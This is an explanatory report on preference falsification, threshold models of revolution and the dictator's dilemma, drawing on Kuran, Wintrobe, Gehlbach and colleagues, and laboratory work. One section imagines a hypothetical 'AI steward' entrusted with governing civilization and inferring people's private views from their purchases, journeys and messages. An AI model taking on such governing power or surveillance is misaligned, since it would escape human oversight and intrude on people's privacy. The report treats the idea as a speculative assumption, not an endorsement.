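# Preference falsification and the information problem of all-powerful rulers

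## What rulers need to know and how it is kept from them

Preference falsification means expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social or political pressure. Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, coined the term in the 1980s and used it to explain why governments that looked secure have sometimes fallen within months. It is part of a wider problem for rulers, who act largely on what other people tell them. Those people depend on the ruler for their jobs and sometimes for their lives, so they have reasons to shape what the ruler hears. As a result, even a ruler with enormous power may not know what subjects feel or what officials do.

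*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) describes three rulers who misjudged their position. On the eve of the 1789 revolution, Louis XVI of France saw the middle class as his strongest base of support, but it became the core of the revolt. Tsar Nicholas II apparently believed until the last day of his rule that the movement against him was too weak to succeed. In June 1978, seven months before he went into exile, the Shah of Iran still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatic fringe. Others also misjudged the Shah's position. A CIA study of September 1977 found it very secure, and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the uprising. Because Kuran chose these revolutions for having come as surprises, they show that a ruler can be badly wrong about his subjects, but not how often this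 happens.

### Four kinds of information

The Shah was mistaken mainly about loyalty, which is one of four things a ruler needs to know about. A ruler can be well informed about one of them and ignorant of the other three.

A ruler may know which subjects are loyal, in the sense that they would stand by him if a rival had a real chance, and still not know what they want. A subject can be devoted to a king and detest his new tax. Kuran, who grew up in a secular Turkish family, gives an example in the podcast interview *A Conspiracy of Silence* (Hidden Brain, 2020). In the 1960s and 1970s, Turkish state agencies would not hire women who wore headscarves. The rule caused enormous resentment, and some people within the secular elite could see it building. They kept quiet because anyone who opposed the rule would have looked like an enemy of the country's modernization. The leaders could count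 on these people to support the secular state and still not hear from them that one of its policies was likely to backfire.

A ruler also needs to know what is happening on the ground, such as the size of the harvest or the spread of a disease, and whether officials are carrying out orders or stealing. In practice these are hard to separate, because officials write most of the reports about conditions on the ground. If a provincial governor reports a full granary after selling half the grain, the ruler is wrong about both the food supply and the governor. Governments can also falsify their own records. *The Power of the Powerless* (Havel 1979), an essay on communist Czechoslovakia by a dissident writer who later became the country's president, includes statistics among the many things the regime falsified. A minister who used those figures for planning would have been misled by his own government.

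### Private and public preferences

A person's private preference is what they would express if no one could reward or punish them for it. Kuran describes it as the position they would take in a secret ballot. Their public preference is what they actually express to others. When the two differ because of social or political pressure, the person is falsifying a preference.

In the Hidden Brain interview, Kuran gives the everyday example of a group of friends deciding how to spend an evening. Each supposes that the others want to watch a film and agrees in order to seem cooperative, so they all sit through a film that few or none of them wanted to see. As they leave, they tell the host they had a good time. The host concludes that they love films and suggests another one at the next gathering. The false reports spoil one evening and also leave a false belief that shapes later decisions.

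The best-known political example is Havel's greengrocer, who displays a poster with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots in his shop window. Head office delivered it with the vegetables, and he puts it up because everyone does and because refusing could bring trouble. Havel supposes that most such shopkeepers never think about the slogan. The poster signals to the greengrocer's superiors, and to possible informers, that he is obedient and should be left in peace. If he stopped putting up posters and said what he thought at meetings, he would be moved from manager to a lower-paid job in the warehouse, and his children's chances of higher education would suffer. The preference he falsifies is therefore about the regime and has little to do with the unity of workers. If he privately supported the regime, he would not be falsifying his preference, but nobody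 looking at the window could tell the difference.

Preference falsification is broader than self-censorship. Someone who self-censors in a meeting keeps quiet, while someone who falsifies a preference may speak warmly for the side they want to lose. People can also falsify preferences through conduct, which matters for a ruler who hopes to ignore what people say and watch what they do. Economists often assume that choices reveal preferences, so that someone who buys tea rather than coffee wanted tea. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, objects that this is either trivial or false. A man who joins a riot against the government has shown that he would rather riot than not, but this doesn't show that he wants a new government, since he may simply have thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

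Under any of these definitions, a private preference can be unwise or poorly considered. People can be mistaken about what would be good for them, and they may have no settled view on a question until someone asks. A ruler who learned every private preference would know what people would say if they felt free to speak, but would still have to judge what to do.

### Three motives for a false report

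Kuran combines the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand into a single term and weighs them against the discomfort of betraying one's own convictions. Separating these pressures into fear of punishment, hope of advantage and concern for one's image helps show what a ruler can do about false reports.

Fear is the most obvious reason people hide what they think. The greengrocer is afraid of losing his post, and people in harsher states fear for their lives. In 2013 the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un had his uncle seized at a large meeting of the ruling party and later executed. As Kuran tells Hidden Brain, this showed the country that neither rank nor family would protect anyone, and that no one would help a victim, since even the powerful people in the hall sat still while it happened.

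People can have a reason to misstate what they want even when they don't fear the government, because they hope to gain by it. In a 1954 paper on public goods, which are goods such as street lighting that everyone can use at once and nobody can be shut out of, the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much he wants such a good (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, Economic Sociology, 2017). For example, a flood wall might cost 3,000 and be worth 50 to each of 100 households, so it is worth building. The government asks each household what the wall is worth to it, promises to build if the answers add up to at least 3,000, and divides the cost in proportion to the answers. If everyone is honest, the answers total 5,000 and each household pays 30. If one household answers 10 and the rest stay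 honest, the total is 4,960, so the wall is still built and that household pays only about 6. But if all 100 households reason this way and answer 10, the total is 1,000 and the wall isn't built.

This is strategic misreporting, which means giving a false report to get a better decision for oneself, whether or not one fears the decision-maker. Whether people overstate or understate depends on the rule. If the size of its answer doesn't affect its bill, a household that badly wants the wall does better to exaggerate.

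Concern for image is about what other people will think. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), a study of how surveys go wrong on delicate subjects, traces dishonest answers to a fear that others will "judge or punish" the respondent. People can fear judgment even when they face no punishment. A wedding guest who praises a meal she disliked would not be penalized for honesty, but she does not want to hurt her hosts or seem ungracious. Concern for image can be very strong. Econlib, an economics website, retells an anecdote in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt was riding a horse heading straight for the edge of a steep hillside. He thought of calling for help but froze, because part of him preferred the risk of going over to the certainty of looking stupid.

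A person's self-image matters as well. Havel remarks that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though it would be true. The workers' slogan spares him this shame, because he can ask what is wrong with workers uniting.

In real cases the motives mix, and it is hard to sort them out afterwards. Kuran recounts in the Hidden Brain interview that a *New York Times* reporter went to Prague after the fall of communism to find out how the Communists were faring and could not find any. People who had made careers in the party said they had only played along to get ahead and feed their children, which suggests they had acted in hope of advantage. But some of them may have been falsifying their preferences for a second time, since Kuran also points out that in East Germany it had become hazardous after the fall to admit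 having sincerely believed in the old regime.

The division matters because a kind ruler removes only the fear of punishment. The households by the river have the same reason to understate what the wall is worth whether the government is cruel or gentle. A ruler who gives the most help to the neediest may even strengthen that motive, since claiming need now brings more help. Kindness doesn't remove the wish to look good either, because people often most want to look good in front of someone they admire.

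Fear does not vanish as soon as a ruler becomes kind, because subjects also punish one another. Czechoslovakia had relatively few political prisoners in the period Kuran describes. But when Havel and a few friends signed Charter 77, a declaration that asked the state to respect certain human rights, the government began vilifying them and expected citizens to join in. Millions of people, including schoolchildren, wrote to newspapers to condemn the signatories. Friends crossed the street to avoid greeting them, though by Kuran's account some secretly admired what they had done. A new and gentler ruler would still govern people with these habits, and would have to convince them that the old rules no longer held.

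### Concealed and dispersed knowledge

Rulers lack some knowledge that nobody is hiding from them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts an economic planner would need exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of separate people. They include "the particular circumstances of time and place": a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that may be gone next week. Hayek wrote that statistics cannot convey this kind of knowledge to a central authority, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. He concluded that the authority must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. Kuran's problem is different, because people who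 falsify their preferences know the answer and have a reason not to give it. Better data collection does not by itself make them honest, and a ruler who made it safe to speak would still lack the knowledge that no one had gathered. The two problems make each other worse, though, since a governor who has sold the grain in a granary can lie about it most easily when nobody else has looked inside.

### The dictator's dilemma and the AI steward

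The phrase "dictator's dilemma" has two meanings. In writing about the internet under authoritarian government, it refers to the choice between an open network, which helps the economy but also lets opponents organize, and a closed one, which protects political control but hurts the economy. The economist Wintrobe (1998) uses it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* to mean that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about their loyalty, and so the less secure he is. This report uses Wintrobe's meaning, since only that one concerns what a ruler can know.

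Kuran and Wintrobe wrote about human rulers. An AI steward is a hypothetical superintelligent AI with good intentions that people have entrusted with governing or looking after civilization. Superintelligent means far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. No such system exists, and the definition takes its good intentions for granted, which would be a large assumption in reality. The case is useful because it changes two things. A steward would have no wish to punish people for their opinions, and it might be much better than any secret police at working out what they think. Any conclusions about it must be inferred from research on human rulers and present-day AI systems, neither of which is a close match.

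People disagree about whether a steward would know the truth partly because they disagree about how much people hide. If most people say roughly what they think on most topics, a steward starts with good information and the Shah's experience is a poor guide. They also disagree about whether people hide things mainly out of fear. If so, a steward that people trusted not to hurt them would hear the truth about most things. A harmless steward that people believed to be dangerous, however, would get the same answers as a dangerous one. If people mostly misreport to gain something or to look good, the steward's gentleness would make much less difference.

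Another disagreement is over whether inference can reveal what people do not say. A steward could compare a person's words with years of purchases, journeys and messages, and few people keep up a pretence everywhere. But suppose one greengrocer is content and another is bitter, yet both hang the poster, vote as expected and attend the same meetings. Economists call this pooling, because people with different private preferences behave identically and their behaviour does not distinguish them. How far intelligence helps depends on whether the two men differ in anything the steward can see.

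People who know that a steward can read their conduct may start to manage it, and in time they may come to want different things. The secret ballot works as Kuran's measure of private preferences because voters believe that nobody can link them to their votes. Voters would find it hard to keep believing this if a steward could infer every vote.

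## Kuran's account of why people hide what they want

Kuran developed his theory in two 1987 papers and turned it into a model of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He applied it to Eastern Europe in 1991 and expanded it into a book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, in 1995. The theory starts with one person deciding what to say in public, a decision that depends on what other people are saying.

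### What a person weighs before speaking

In the book, a person choosing a public position weighs its effect on the outcome, the reputation it will earn him, and the discomfort of being untrue to himself. Rasmusen (1998), in a review of the book, imagines a man who wants a policy set at 30 on some scale. He would feel most honest saying 30, but the people around him would treat him best if he said 70. He may say 30 if he cares little about his reputation, or 70 if he thinks his words cannot change the policy and doesn't much mind misstating his view. Rasmusen thinks the man will more likely pick a number in between.

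In Kuran's 1989 model, a person deciding which preference to express in public weighs only reputation against integrity. He treats the government as given, however much he dislikes it, because one person among millions has almost no influence over who governs. Misery therefore does not automatically lead to revolt. A hungry peasant who rises up alone stays hungry and also faces punishment. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He also cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent in France from 1830 to 1960.

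The economist Gordon Tullock had already proposed a theory of revolution in which people ignore the outcome and consider only their own gains and losses. Tullock gave no weight to integrity, so in his account a person joins a revolution he finds abominable as soon as joining benefits him more than staying out. In Kuran's version, a person switches sides only when the rewards of switching exceed those of staying by enough to make up for the discomfort of lying. He thinks this better fits Iran, where many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but some held out at great danger to themselves even after the Shah fell.

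### How the threshold arises

The model has a government at position 0 and an opposition at position 1. Each person has a private preference x somewhere between them and must side publicly with one or the other. (Kuran assumes that staying independent never pays, partly because political parties deal harshly with free thinkers.) If S is the share of people expected to side with the opposition, the two choices are worth:

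- supporting the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

f and F stand for the reputation a person gains by siding with the government and the opposition, respectively. Each grows with the number of people on that side, because supporters of a cause give one another company and a sense of importance. N stands for integrity, which is larger the closer a person's public position is to his private one. He sides with the opposition when F(S) − f(1 − S) is greater than N(1 − x) − N(x). The left-hand side of this inequality rises as the opposition grows, while the right-hand side doesn't depend on anyone else and is lower for people who dislike the government more. A person's threshold is the value of S at which the two expressions are equal, which is the share of others who must openly oppose the regime before he will too.

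Suppose, for illustration, that each side's reputational reward equals its share of support, and that N is 0.8 times its argument, so that perfect honesty is worth 0.8. A person then joins the opposition if S > 0.9 − 0.8x. Someone who wholly favours the opposition (x = 1) joins once more than 10 percent of people have done so. Someone in the middle joins once more than half have, and someone who wholly favours the government joins only once more than 90 percent have. If nobody has yet spoken out, even the people who most want change stay quiet.

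The idea of a threshold comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978) applied it to people deciding whether to join a riot, and called those with a threshold of zero "instigators" because they will riot when no one else does. Kuran explained thresholds by the gap between private and public preferences. A person's threshold depends on how much they privately dislike the government, and nobody else can see it because people have good reason to hide that dislike.

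### Two societies that look alike

A well-known example from Kuran's work on the revolutions of 1989 uses a society of ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a certain share of the population does. Their thresholds, in percent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which brings open opposition to 10 percent. The next two people would join at 20 percent, so nobody else joins, and the other nine citizens appear loyal.

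Now suppose the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, perhaps because an official insults him or because he decides that the police have become less brutal. All the other thresholds stay the same. He joins the first dissident, which brings the opposition to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings it to 30 percent and draws in the fourth, and so on until 90 percent of the society is in open opposition. Only the last person, with a threshold of 100, still supports the government.

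Until the second person acts, both societies appear to consist of one dissident and nine loyal citizens. The ruler, a foreign intelligence service and the dissident himself all cannot tell them apart. Neither can the seven people who would follow the second, since each sees the others supporting the government and may conclude that they mean it. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people wrongly believe that their own view is a minority one.

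Knowing the general level of discontent would not help much either. The average threshold is 47 in the stable society and 46 in the one that collapses. If the first person kept a threshold of 0 and the other nine all had thresholds of 20, the average would be only 18, yet opposition would stop at one person because nobody would be willing to go second. A ruler who could measure only the average willingness to rebel would wrongly pick this society as the most dangerous of the three. He would need to know how the thresholds are spread, and especially whether there is a gap near the bottom.

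*Sparks and prairie fires* makes the same point for a large population. In two of its cases, the government begins with unanimous public support. In the first, open support for the opposition grows to 80 percent, but only if people come to expect more than half the population to back it. In the second, everyone switches once the expected share passes 20 percent. Kuran defines revolutionary potential as the size of the change minus the push needed to cause it, which gives 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. He also describes a society in which a fifth of the people want change as strongly as the model allows, but nobody says so.

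Once the cascade starts, the ruler learns what people think, but usually too late to use it. In 1978 the Shah tried to meet some of the opposition's demands by abolishing the Women's Ministry and jailing several of his former ministers. Kuran doubts that larger concessions would have worked, because nobody would have believed the Shah's sudden conversion to fundamentalist Islam. The people who replace a fallen ruler have seen how quickly public support can vanish. Kuran suggests this is a major reason revolutionary governments turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution.

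### Eastern Europe in 1989

The best-known application of the theory is to the communist governments of Eastern Europe. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) argues that East Europeans who despised their governments hid their contempt so well that they misled one another about whether an uprising could succeed. Their silence made the governments look invincible, but it also meant that open opposition could grow very quickly if enough people lost their fear of speaking.

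That fear had rested partly on the Soviet army, which crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the army seemed much less likely to intervene, so protest became less dangerous and thresholds fell across the region. Each protest then lowered the risk of the next. A Los Angeles Times (1989) report from that November described how successful demonstrations reduced the fear of reprisals and drew thousands more people to the next one, while television carried pictures of the protests into neighbouring countries. Kuran thinks that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army.

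Protests may also have taught people more than how many others opposed the government. Tom Slee's blog post *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) summarizes the work of Kuran and of the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who also wrote about 1989. On this account, marchers reveal how widespread discontent is, but they can also reveal what the state is like and how it has treated others. Someone who had privately supported the government might change his mind after learning this, which would mean he had not been falsifying his preference before.

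Kuran emphasizes how few people saw the revolutions coming. He cites, among others, the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who reported on the opposition movements at first hand. After Poland's government reached an agreement with the Solidarity movement, Garton Ash wrote in June 1989 that almost no one had imagined the gulf between them could be bridged so quickly. Czechoslovakia's dissidents launched a petition called *Several Sentences* that summer, but long afterwards the American-funded station Radio Free Europe was still mocking the country as a "bleak island" of slightly reformed Stalinism, according to *Bleak Island* (2009), an article in the Czech magazine Respekt. By November one of the station's senior analysts told the Los Angeles Times that "we have to adjust our sights or buy a new pair of glasses". Rulers were no better at seeing what was coming. In December, Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu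 was still addressing a crowd assembled to cheer him when it turned on him.

Statements made at the time are better evidence of whether a revolution surprised people than later recollections are. Kuran cites experiments on hindsight by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how something turned out tended to think they had expected it. Kuran believes historians make a similar mistake. After a revolution, people talk freely about their old grievances, so a writer can easily list causes that make the collapse look inevitable, even though the government had no such list before it fell.

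However, surprise alone does not show that hidden preferences were the cause. An observer who knew what Czechs and East Germans thought of their governments would still have been surprised in 1989 if he had expected Soviet tanks to arrive. The theory allows for this, since a lower risk of punishment reduces thresholds, but in that case observers lacked information about Moscow as much as about public opinion. Evidence of what people privately thought beforehand would help separate the two explanations. Kuran drew on some, including surveys of how people in five of the communist countries would vote if they could. The Czechoslovak government also had its own opinion polls, and every issue of its polling bulletin reminded researchers not to show it even to friends and acquaintances. Officials may have learned from these polls, but citizens could not use them to find out how many others shared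 their views.

### A laboratory test

Historians rarely have a record of what each person privately wanted. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) avoided this problem by using payments to give people known preferences. At the University of California, Irvine, 288 students played a game in 24 groups of twelve. In each round, every player learned privately whether they were an X-type or a Y-type and then chose X or Y. Afterwards everyone saw how many players had made each choice. Players earned more when more of the group chose as they did, which represented reputation, and more when their choice matched their own type, which represented integrity.

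All twelve players began as X-types. In half the groups, exactly one player became a Y-type in each later round, so that all had changed by round 13. In the other half, there was a 75 percent chance of one player changing in each round. The players knew these rules but not when they would change. A game lasted 20 rounds, and each group played two games.

The experimenters also varied the pressure to conform. A choice that matched a player's type paid $9 if the whole group made it, and proportionally less if only some did. A choice against type paid at most $3 in the low-pressure groups and $6.43 in the high-pressure groups. In a high-pressure group where everyone else chose X, a Y-type would earn $6.43 by going along and 75 cents by choosing Y alone. If all twelve players chose Y, the same player would earn $9.

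Y-types could do better by switching to Y together once there were enough of them. In the low-pressure game four were enough, since each would earn $3 by choosing Y and only $2.25 by going back to X alone. In the high-pressure game it took six. The remaining X-types would do better to switch to Y as well once there were nine Y-types under low pressure, or seven under high pressure. Duffy and Lafky therefore expected strong pressure to delay the change but make it faster once it began.

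The results of Duffy and Lafky broadly matched this:

| Pressure to conform | Change in types | Choices against own type | Rounds until a quarter chose Y | Rounds from a quarter to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One per round | 9% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| High | One per round | 24% | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Low | 75% chance per round | 11% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| High | 75% chance per round | 31% | 11.3 | 2.0 |

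The percentages cover both games, but the timings cover only the second. Two of the twelve high-pressure groups never switched to Y in either game, even after every member had come to prefer it. These groups raise the high-pressure averages in the fourth column because the experimenters counted them as switching in round 21. In the second game, Y-types in these two groups chose Y only 3 percent and 1 percent of the time, according to *Living a Lie* (Duffy and Lafky 2018), an earlier version of the study. Each member earned about $6.43 a round when they could have earned up to $9.

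One result complicates Kuran's account. In the groups where exactly one person changed each round, players could work out how many of the others now preferred Y, yet many still chose against their own type. Uncertainty also did not delay the switch once the researchers allowed for the slower spread of the new preference. Players therefore did not have to be ignorant of others' preferences to falsify their own, because not wanting to move first was enough. The uncertainty in this experiment was mild, though, since everyone knew which way preferences were moving and roughly how fast, and a citizen of East Germany in 1988 did not know either of these things.

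The experiment supports the link between pressure to conform and late, sudden change. It is weaker evidence about revolutions, since the players risked a few dollars and faced no police, and nobody in the game had the role of a ruler trying to judge the group's mood.

### Objections to the theory

Outside a laboratory, nobody assigns people their preferences, so a historian can always find thresholds to fit what happened. The historian can say that the subjects of a fallen regime resembled the second society of ten and that the subjects of a surviving one resembled the first, so neither outcome can count against the theory. Kuran could reply that this difficulty follows from the theory, since people who hide their preferences also hide their thresholds, but that does not make the theory easier to test. A better reply is that parts of it can be checked without knowing anyone's threshold. If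 anonymous surveys taken before a collapse showed that people were privately as loyal as they seemed in public, preference falsification would explain that collapse poorly. The Irvine experiment also set the payoffs in advance and could have come out differently.

Another complaint is that the theory explains why revolutions are surprising but predicts very little. Kuran accepts much of this, and *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. Refuting that prediction would take a long run of correctly forecast revolutions. The theory does make conditional predictions, for example that a regime becomes more fragile when its ruling elite splits or when a foreign sponsor helps the opposition reward its supporters, but these don't identify which regime will fall or when. Kuran's 1989 paper repeats Tullock's observation that very inefficient regimes, such as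 those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while the North Korean regime is still in place.

The breadth of the approach is also a reason for some caution. Macy and Evtushenko, in a 2020 article on threshold models, list studies that have used related ideas to explain audience booing, crime sprees, failed share offerings and an increase in autism diagnoses. A mechanism that common may be real, but showing that a revolution is compatible with it adds little without evidence that people in that country were waiting for one another. Kuran acknowledges that some large political changes come slowly or after long civil wars, and his 1989 paper does not cover them.

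Critics also say that simple cascade models leave out organization and social networks. In the ten-person example everyone can see everyone else, and the 1989 model assumes that all citizens have the same estimate of the opposition's size. Real people mostly know about their friends, workmates and neighbours. If the second person in the example never hears about the first, the protest does not spread, even if the second person's threshold is 10. Organizations can change this by carrying news, choosing a date for a march and protecting those who go first. In Poland, Solidarity had been doing such work for years before the crowds of 1989 gathered.

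Kuran's 1989 model gives organization some role. It requires a nucleus of opposition around which a movement can form, and an opposition that is better at rewarding its supporters lowers everyone's threshold. He describes leaders as people who are unusually good at detecting a regime's weakness and exposing it to others. He leaves out how such groups form and whom they can reach, which other researchers have studied. *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, a paper on activists, places Kuran's model alongside studies of "critical mass", the number of early contributors needed to make joining worthwhile for others. Those studies looked at how group size, cliques and the shape of social networks affect whether a movement takes off.

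It is also hard to tell from successful revolutions how much organizations contribute. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) presents a mathematical model of revolt in which a small vanguard uses violence to change how much anti-government feeling the public believes there is. Such groups may tend to appear where people are already close to revolt, so they could accompany successful revolutions without doing much to cause them. Kuran could say the same of the opposition movements of 1989. Networks are harder for him to discount, because a ruler who cannot find out his subjects' thresholds may still be able to stop a cascade by preventing those subjects from hearing about one another.

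## The dictator's dilemma and why power can reduce knowledge

Kuran's theory explains why people hide their dislike of a government. Wintrobe's adds that the more a ruler can do to people, the less he can learn from the way they treat him. A well-known example is Nicolae Ceaușescu's speech of December 1989, when he stepped onto a balcony in central Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara and the crowd turned on him. He had reason to expect applause, because in August 1968 tens of thousands of people in Bucharest's Palace Square had cheered when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Film of the 1989 speech shows his shock at the jeers and shouts, four days before he and his wife were executed.

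Ceaușescu knew about the unrest, since it was the subject of his speech, but he apparently did not know that people in the capital were ready to turn on him too. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe him as a victim of the problem Wintrobe identified, but they doubt that repression always makes a ruler less secure.

### Wintrobe's argument

Wintrobe points out that a dictator cannot use threats or vast sums of money to find out whether his subjects worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. According to the biographer Suetonius, the Greek cities that held musical contests began sending Nero every available prize. He gave their delegates the first audience of the day and invited them to private dinners. Some of them begged him to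 sing there and applauded wildly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

The Greeks had something to gain from pleasing Nero, and that was enough to make their applause worthless as evidence of what they thought of his playing, even though nobody in this story threatens them. A delegate who wanted a favour for his city would have asked for another song whether or not he liked the playing.

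The idea is much older than Wintrobe. In Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, the poet Simonides supposes a tyrant must enjoy hearing so much praise and so little criticism. Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, replies that he gets no pleasure from either. He suspects the people who praise him of flattery and assumes those who keep quiet are thinking ill of him.

In its strongest form, the argument starts from the fact that a ruler can learn about loyalty only from what people say and do, and his power lets him reward or punish nearly all of it. Under a weak ruler, disloyal people have little reason to pretend, so praise is some evidence of loyalty. As he grows stronger, more of them copy the loyal, until everyone behaves alike and he can't tell the two groups apart, a result known as pooling. He can't fix this by ordering people to be frank, because they will be only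 as frank as they think he wants. Demanding greater sacrifices as proof of loyalty also fails if disloyal people would rather make them than be exposed. The ruler therefore can't know whom to trust, and Wintrobe concludes that greater power gives him more reason to be afraid.

This conclusion combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about security. A ruler who becomes more repressive may know less and still be safer, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt.

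### A model of the dilemma

Gehlbach and colleagues built a mathematical model to weigh these two effects. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, but neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both begin with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular. They then see a public sign of his popularity, such as how a crowd behaves. A popular ruler always appears popular. An unpopular ruler appears popular with probability q, which rises with repression because more people falsify their preferences.

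After seeing the sign, the ruler decides whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing reduces his payoff but guarantees that he survives. The opposition sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him. A challenge subtracts k from the opposition's payoff and succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilized. Holding power is worth 1 to either side.

If the ruler appears unpopular, everyone knows that he is, so he mobilizes. If he appears popular, he may really be popular, which has probability p, or he may be unpopular and receiving false support, which has probability (1 − p)q. The chance that the support is real is therefore:

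p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 0.4 and k is 0.3. Out of 100 such rulers, 40 are popular and all of them receive cheers. If q is 0.2, 12 of the 60 unpopular rulers receive cheers too, so the chance that a cheered ruler is popular is 40 in 52, or 0.77. If q is 0.8, 48 unpopular rulers receive cheers and the chance falls to 0.45. If q is 1, every ruler receives cheers and the chance is 0.4, the same as before anyone looked at the crowd.

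The opposition sees the same crowd and stays at home only if the chance that the ruler is unpopular is no more than k, so it must be at least 70 percent sure that his support is real. With these numbers, cheers deter it only while q is at most about 0.29. Above that level the ruler has a dilemma. He can mobilize against a threat that may not exist, or he can save the expense but risk being overthrown.

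His choice depends on what mobilizing costs. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that it is cheaper in a more repressive regime, which already has its security forces on the payroll. For illustration, let the cost be 1 − q. The ruler then mobilizes whenever q is greater than the chance that his support is real, which happens once q passes about 0.55. This gives three levels of repression:

| Chance q that an unpopular ruler appears popular | Ruler's response to cheers | Opposition's response | Ruler's overall chance of survival |
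|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.29 | Does not mobilize | Does not challenge | 100% |
| 0.29 to 0.55 | Does not mobilize | Challenges | Falls from 83% to 67% |
| Above 0.55 | Mobilizes | Does not challenge | 100% |

Under moderate repression, the ruler bets that his public support is sincere, while the opposition bets that it is not. At q = 0.5, he thinks there is a 57 percent chance that he is popular. That is enough for him to take the gamble, because mobilizing would use up half the value of staying in power. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu lost a gamble of this kind. In this example, rulers whose starting reputation, p, is above about 0.62 don't face the gamble, because the middle range of repression disappears.

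A ruler who raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 becomes both less informed and less secure, as Wintrobe feared. If he raises it further to 0.9, he learns almost nothing from cheers but is safe again, because mobilizing force is now so easy that he does it every time. Most of the force he mobilizes may be unnecessary.

The result holds only if mobilization always works. Soldiers can refuse orders, and in Romania the army went over to the protesters soon after the speech. A ruler therefore also needs to know whether his soldiers are loyal, and the same fear may keep disloyal soldiers from revealing themselves.

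The model also assumes the link between repression and ignorance, so it cannot confirm that part of Wintrobe's argument. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, an unsigned replication that found the algebra correct, notes that a single measure of repression determines both how much people hide and how easily the ruler can mobilize. A real ruler might expand his riot police without making people more afraid to speak in private. The replication also mentions research suggesting that very harsh regimes sometimes learn more, because their extreme demands force people to show which side they are on. The basic model leaves out rulers' other sources of information, such as petitions, polls and a partly free press.

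### Elections the ruler can lose

Under moderate repression, the ruler's problem is largely that the opposition doubts his public support is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues show that he can ease this problem by holding a semicompetitive election, in which some opponents may stand but the vote isn't fully free or fair. Winning such an election can be more convincing than public displays of support because he might have lost.

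In the model, the ruler does best with an election he always wins if he is popular. If he is unpopular, he wins by fraud as often as he can while people still take a victory seriously. With the earlier numbers and q at 0.5, an unpopular ruler who has received cheers should win about 57 percent of the time. A victory then raises the chance that he is popular from 57 to 70 percent, which is just enough to deter a challenge. Among rulers who appear popular and don't mobilize, the survival rate rises from 57 to 82 percent, and the rest lose the vote and fall. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who had to step down after losing votes they had allowed.

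The more repressive the regime, the more honest its election has to be to seem credible, because public displays of support before the vote are less convincing. At q = 0.6, an unpopular ruler could win only about 48 percent of the time without the election losing its credibility. Elections are therefore less attractive to very repressive rulers, who can easily mobilize people instead.

Elections can also make a ruler more or less repressive. Suppose the ruler in this example can't raise q above 0.6. Without elections, his best choice is 0.29, the highest level at which cheers still deter the opposition. With elections, he would go up to 0.5, because winning a vote can deter the opposition when cheers no longer do. But if he could reach 0.71, he would do so without elections and stop at 0.5 with them. The abstract of the version published in the American Journal of Political Science (2026)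 mentions only that manipulating information can allow more repression.

### Advisers who tell the ruler what he thinks

A ruler who distrusts crowds can ask the people who work for him. They usually know more than the crowd, but he decides their pay and their careers. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that even an ordinary company has trouble getting honest advice in this situation. When a boss can't measure how well employees work, he has to rely on his own judgment, which gives them a reason to agree with him.

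For example, an engineer finds that a planned canal will take five years to dig, but she knows the minister expects it to take three. He can check her work only by comparing it with his own guess, so an estimate of five years will look careless to him and three and a half will look competent. If she says three and a half, he becomes more confident in his guess because her estimate is close to it.

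Prendergast traced the problem to the employer's need to motivate workers. Rewarding answers that look right encourages effort but also conformity. A firm may therefore do better without bonuses, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Prendergast also found that yes-men are likely to lead to more centralized decisions. In a government, this would put still more weight on the judgment of the ruler everyone is agreeing with.

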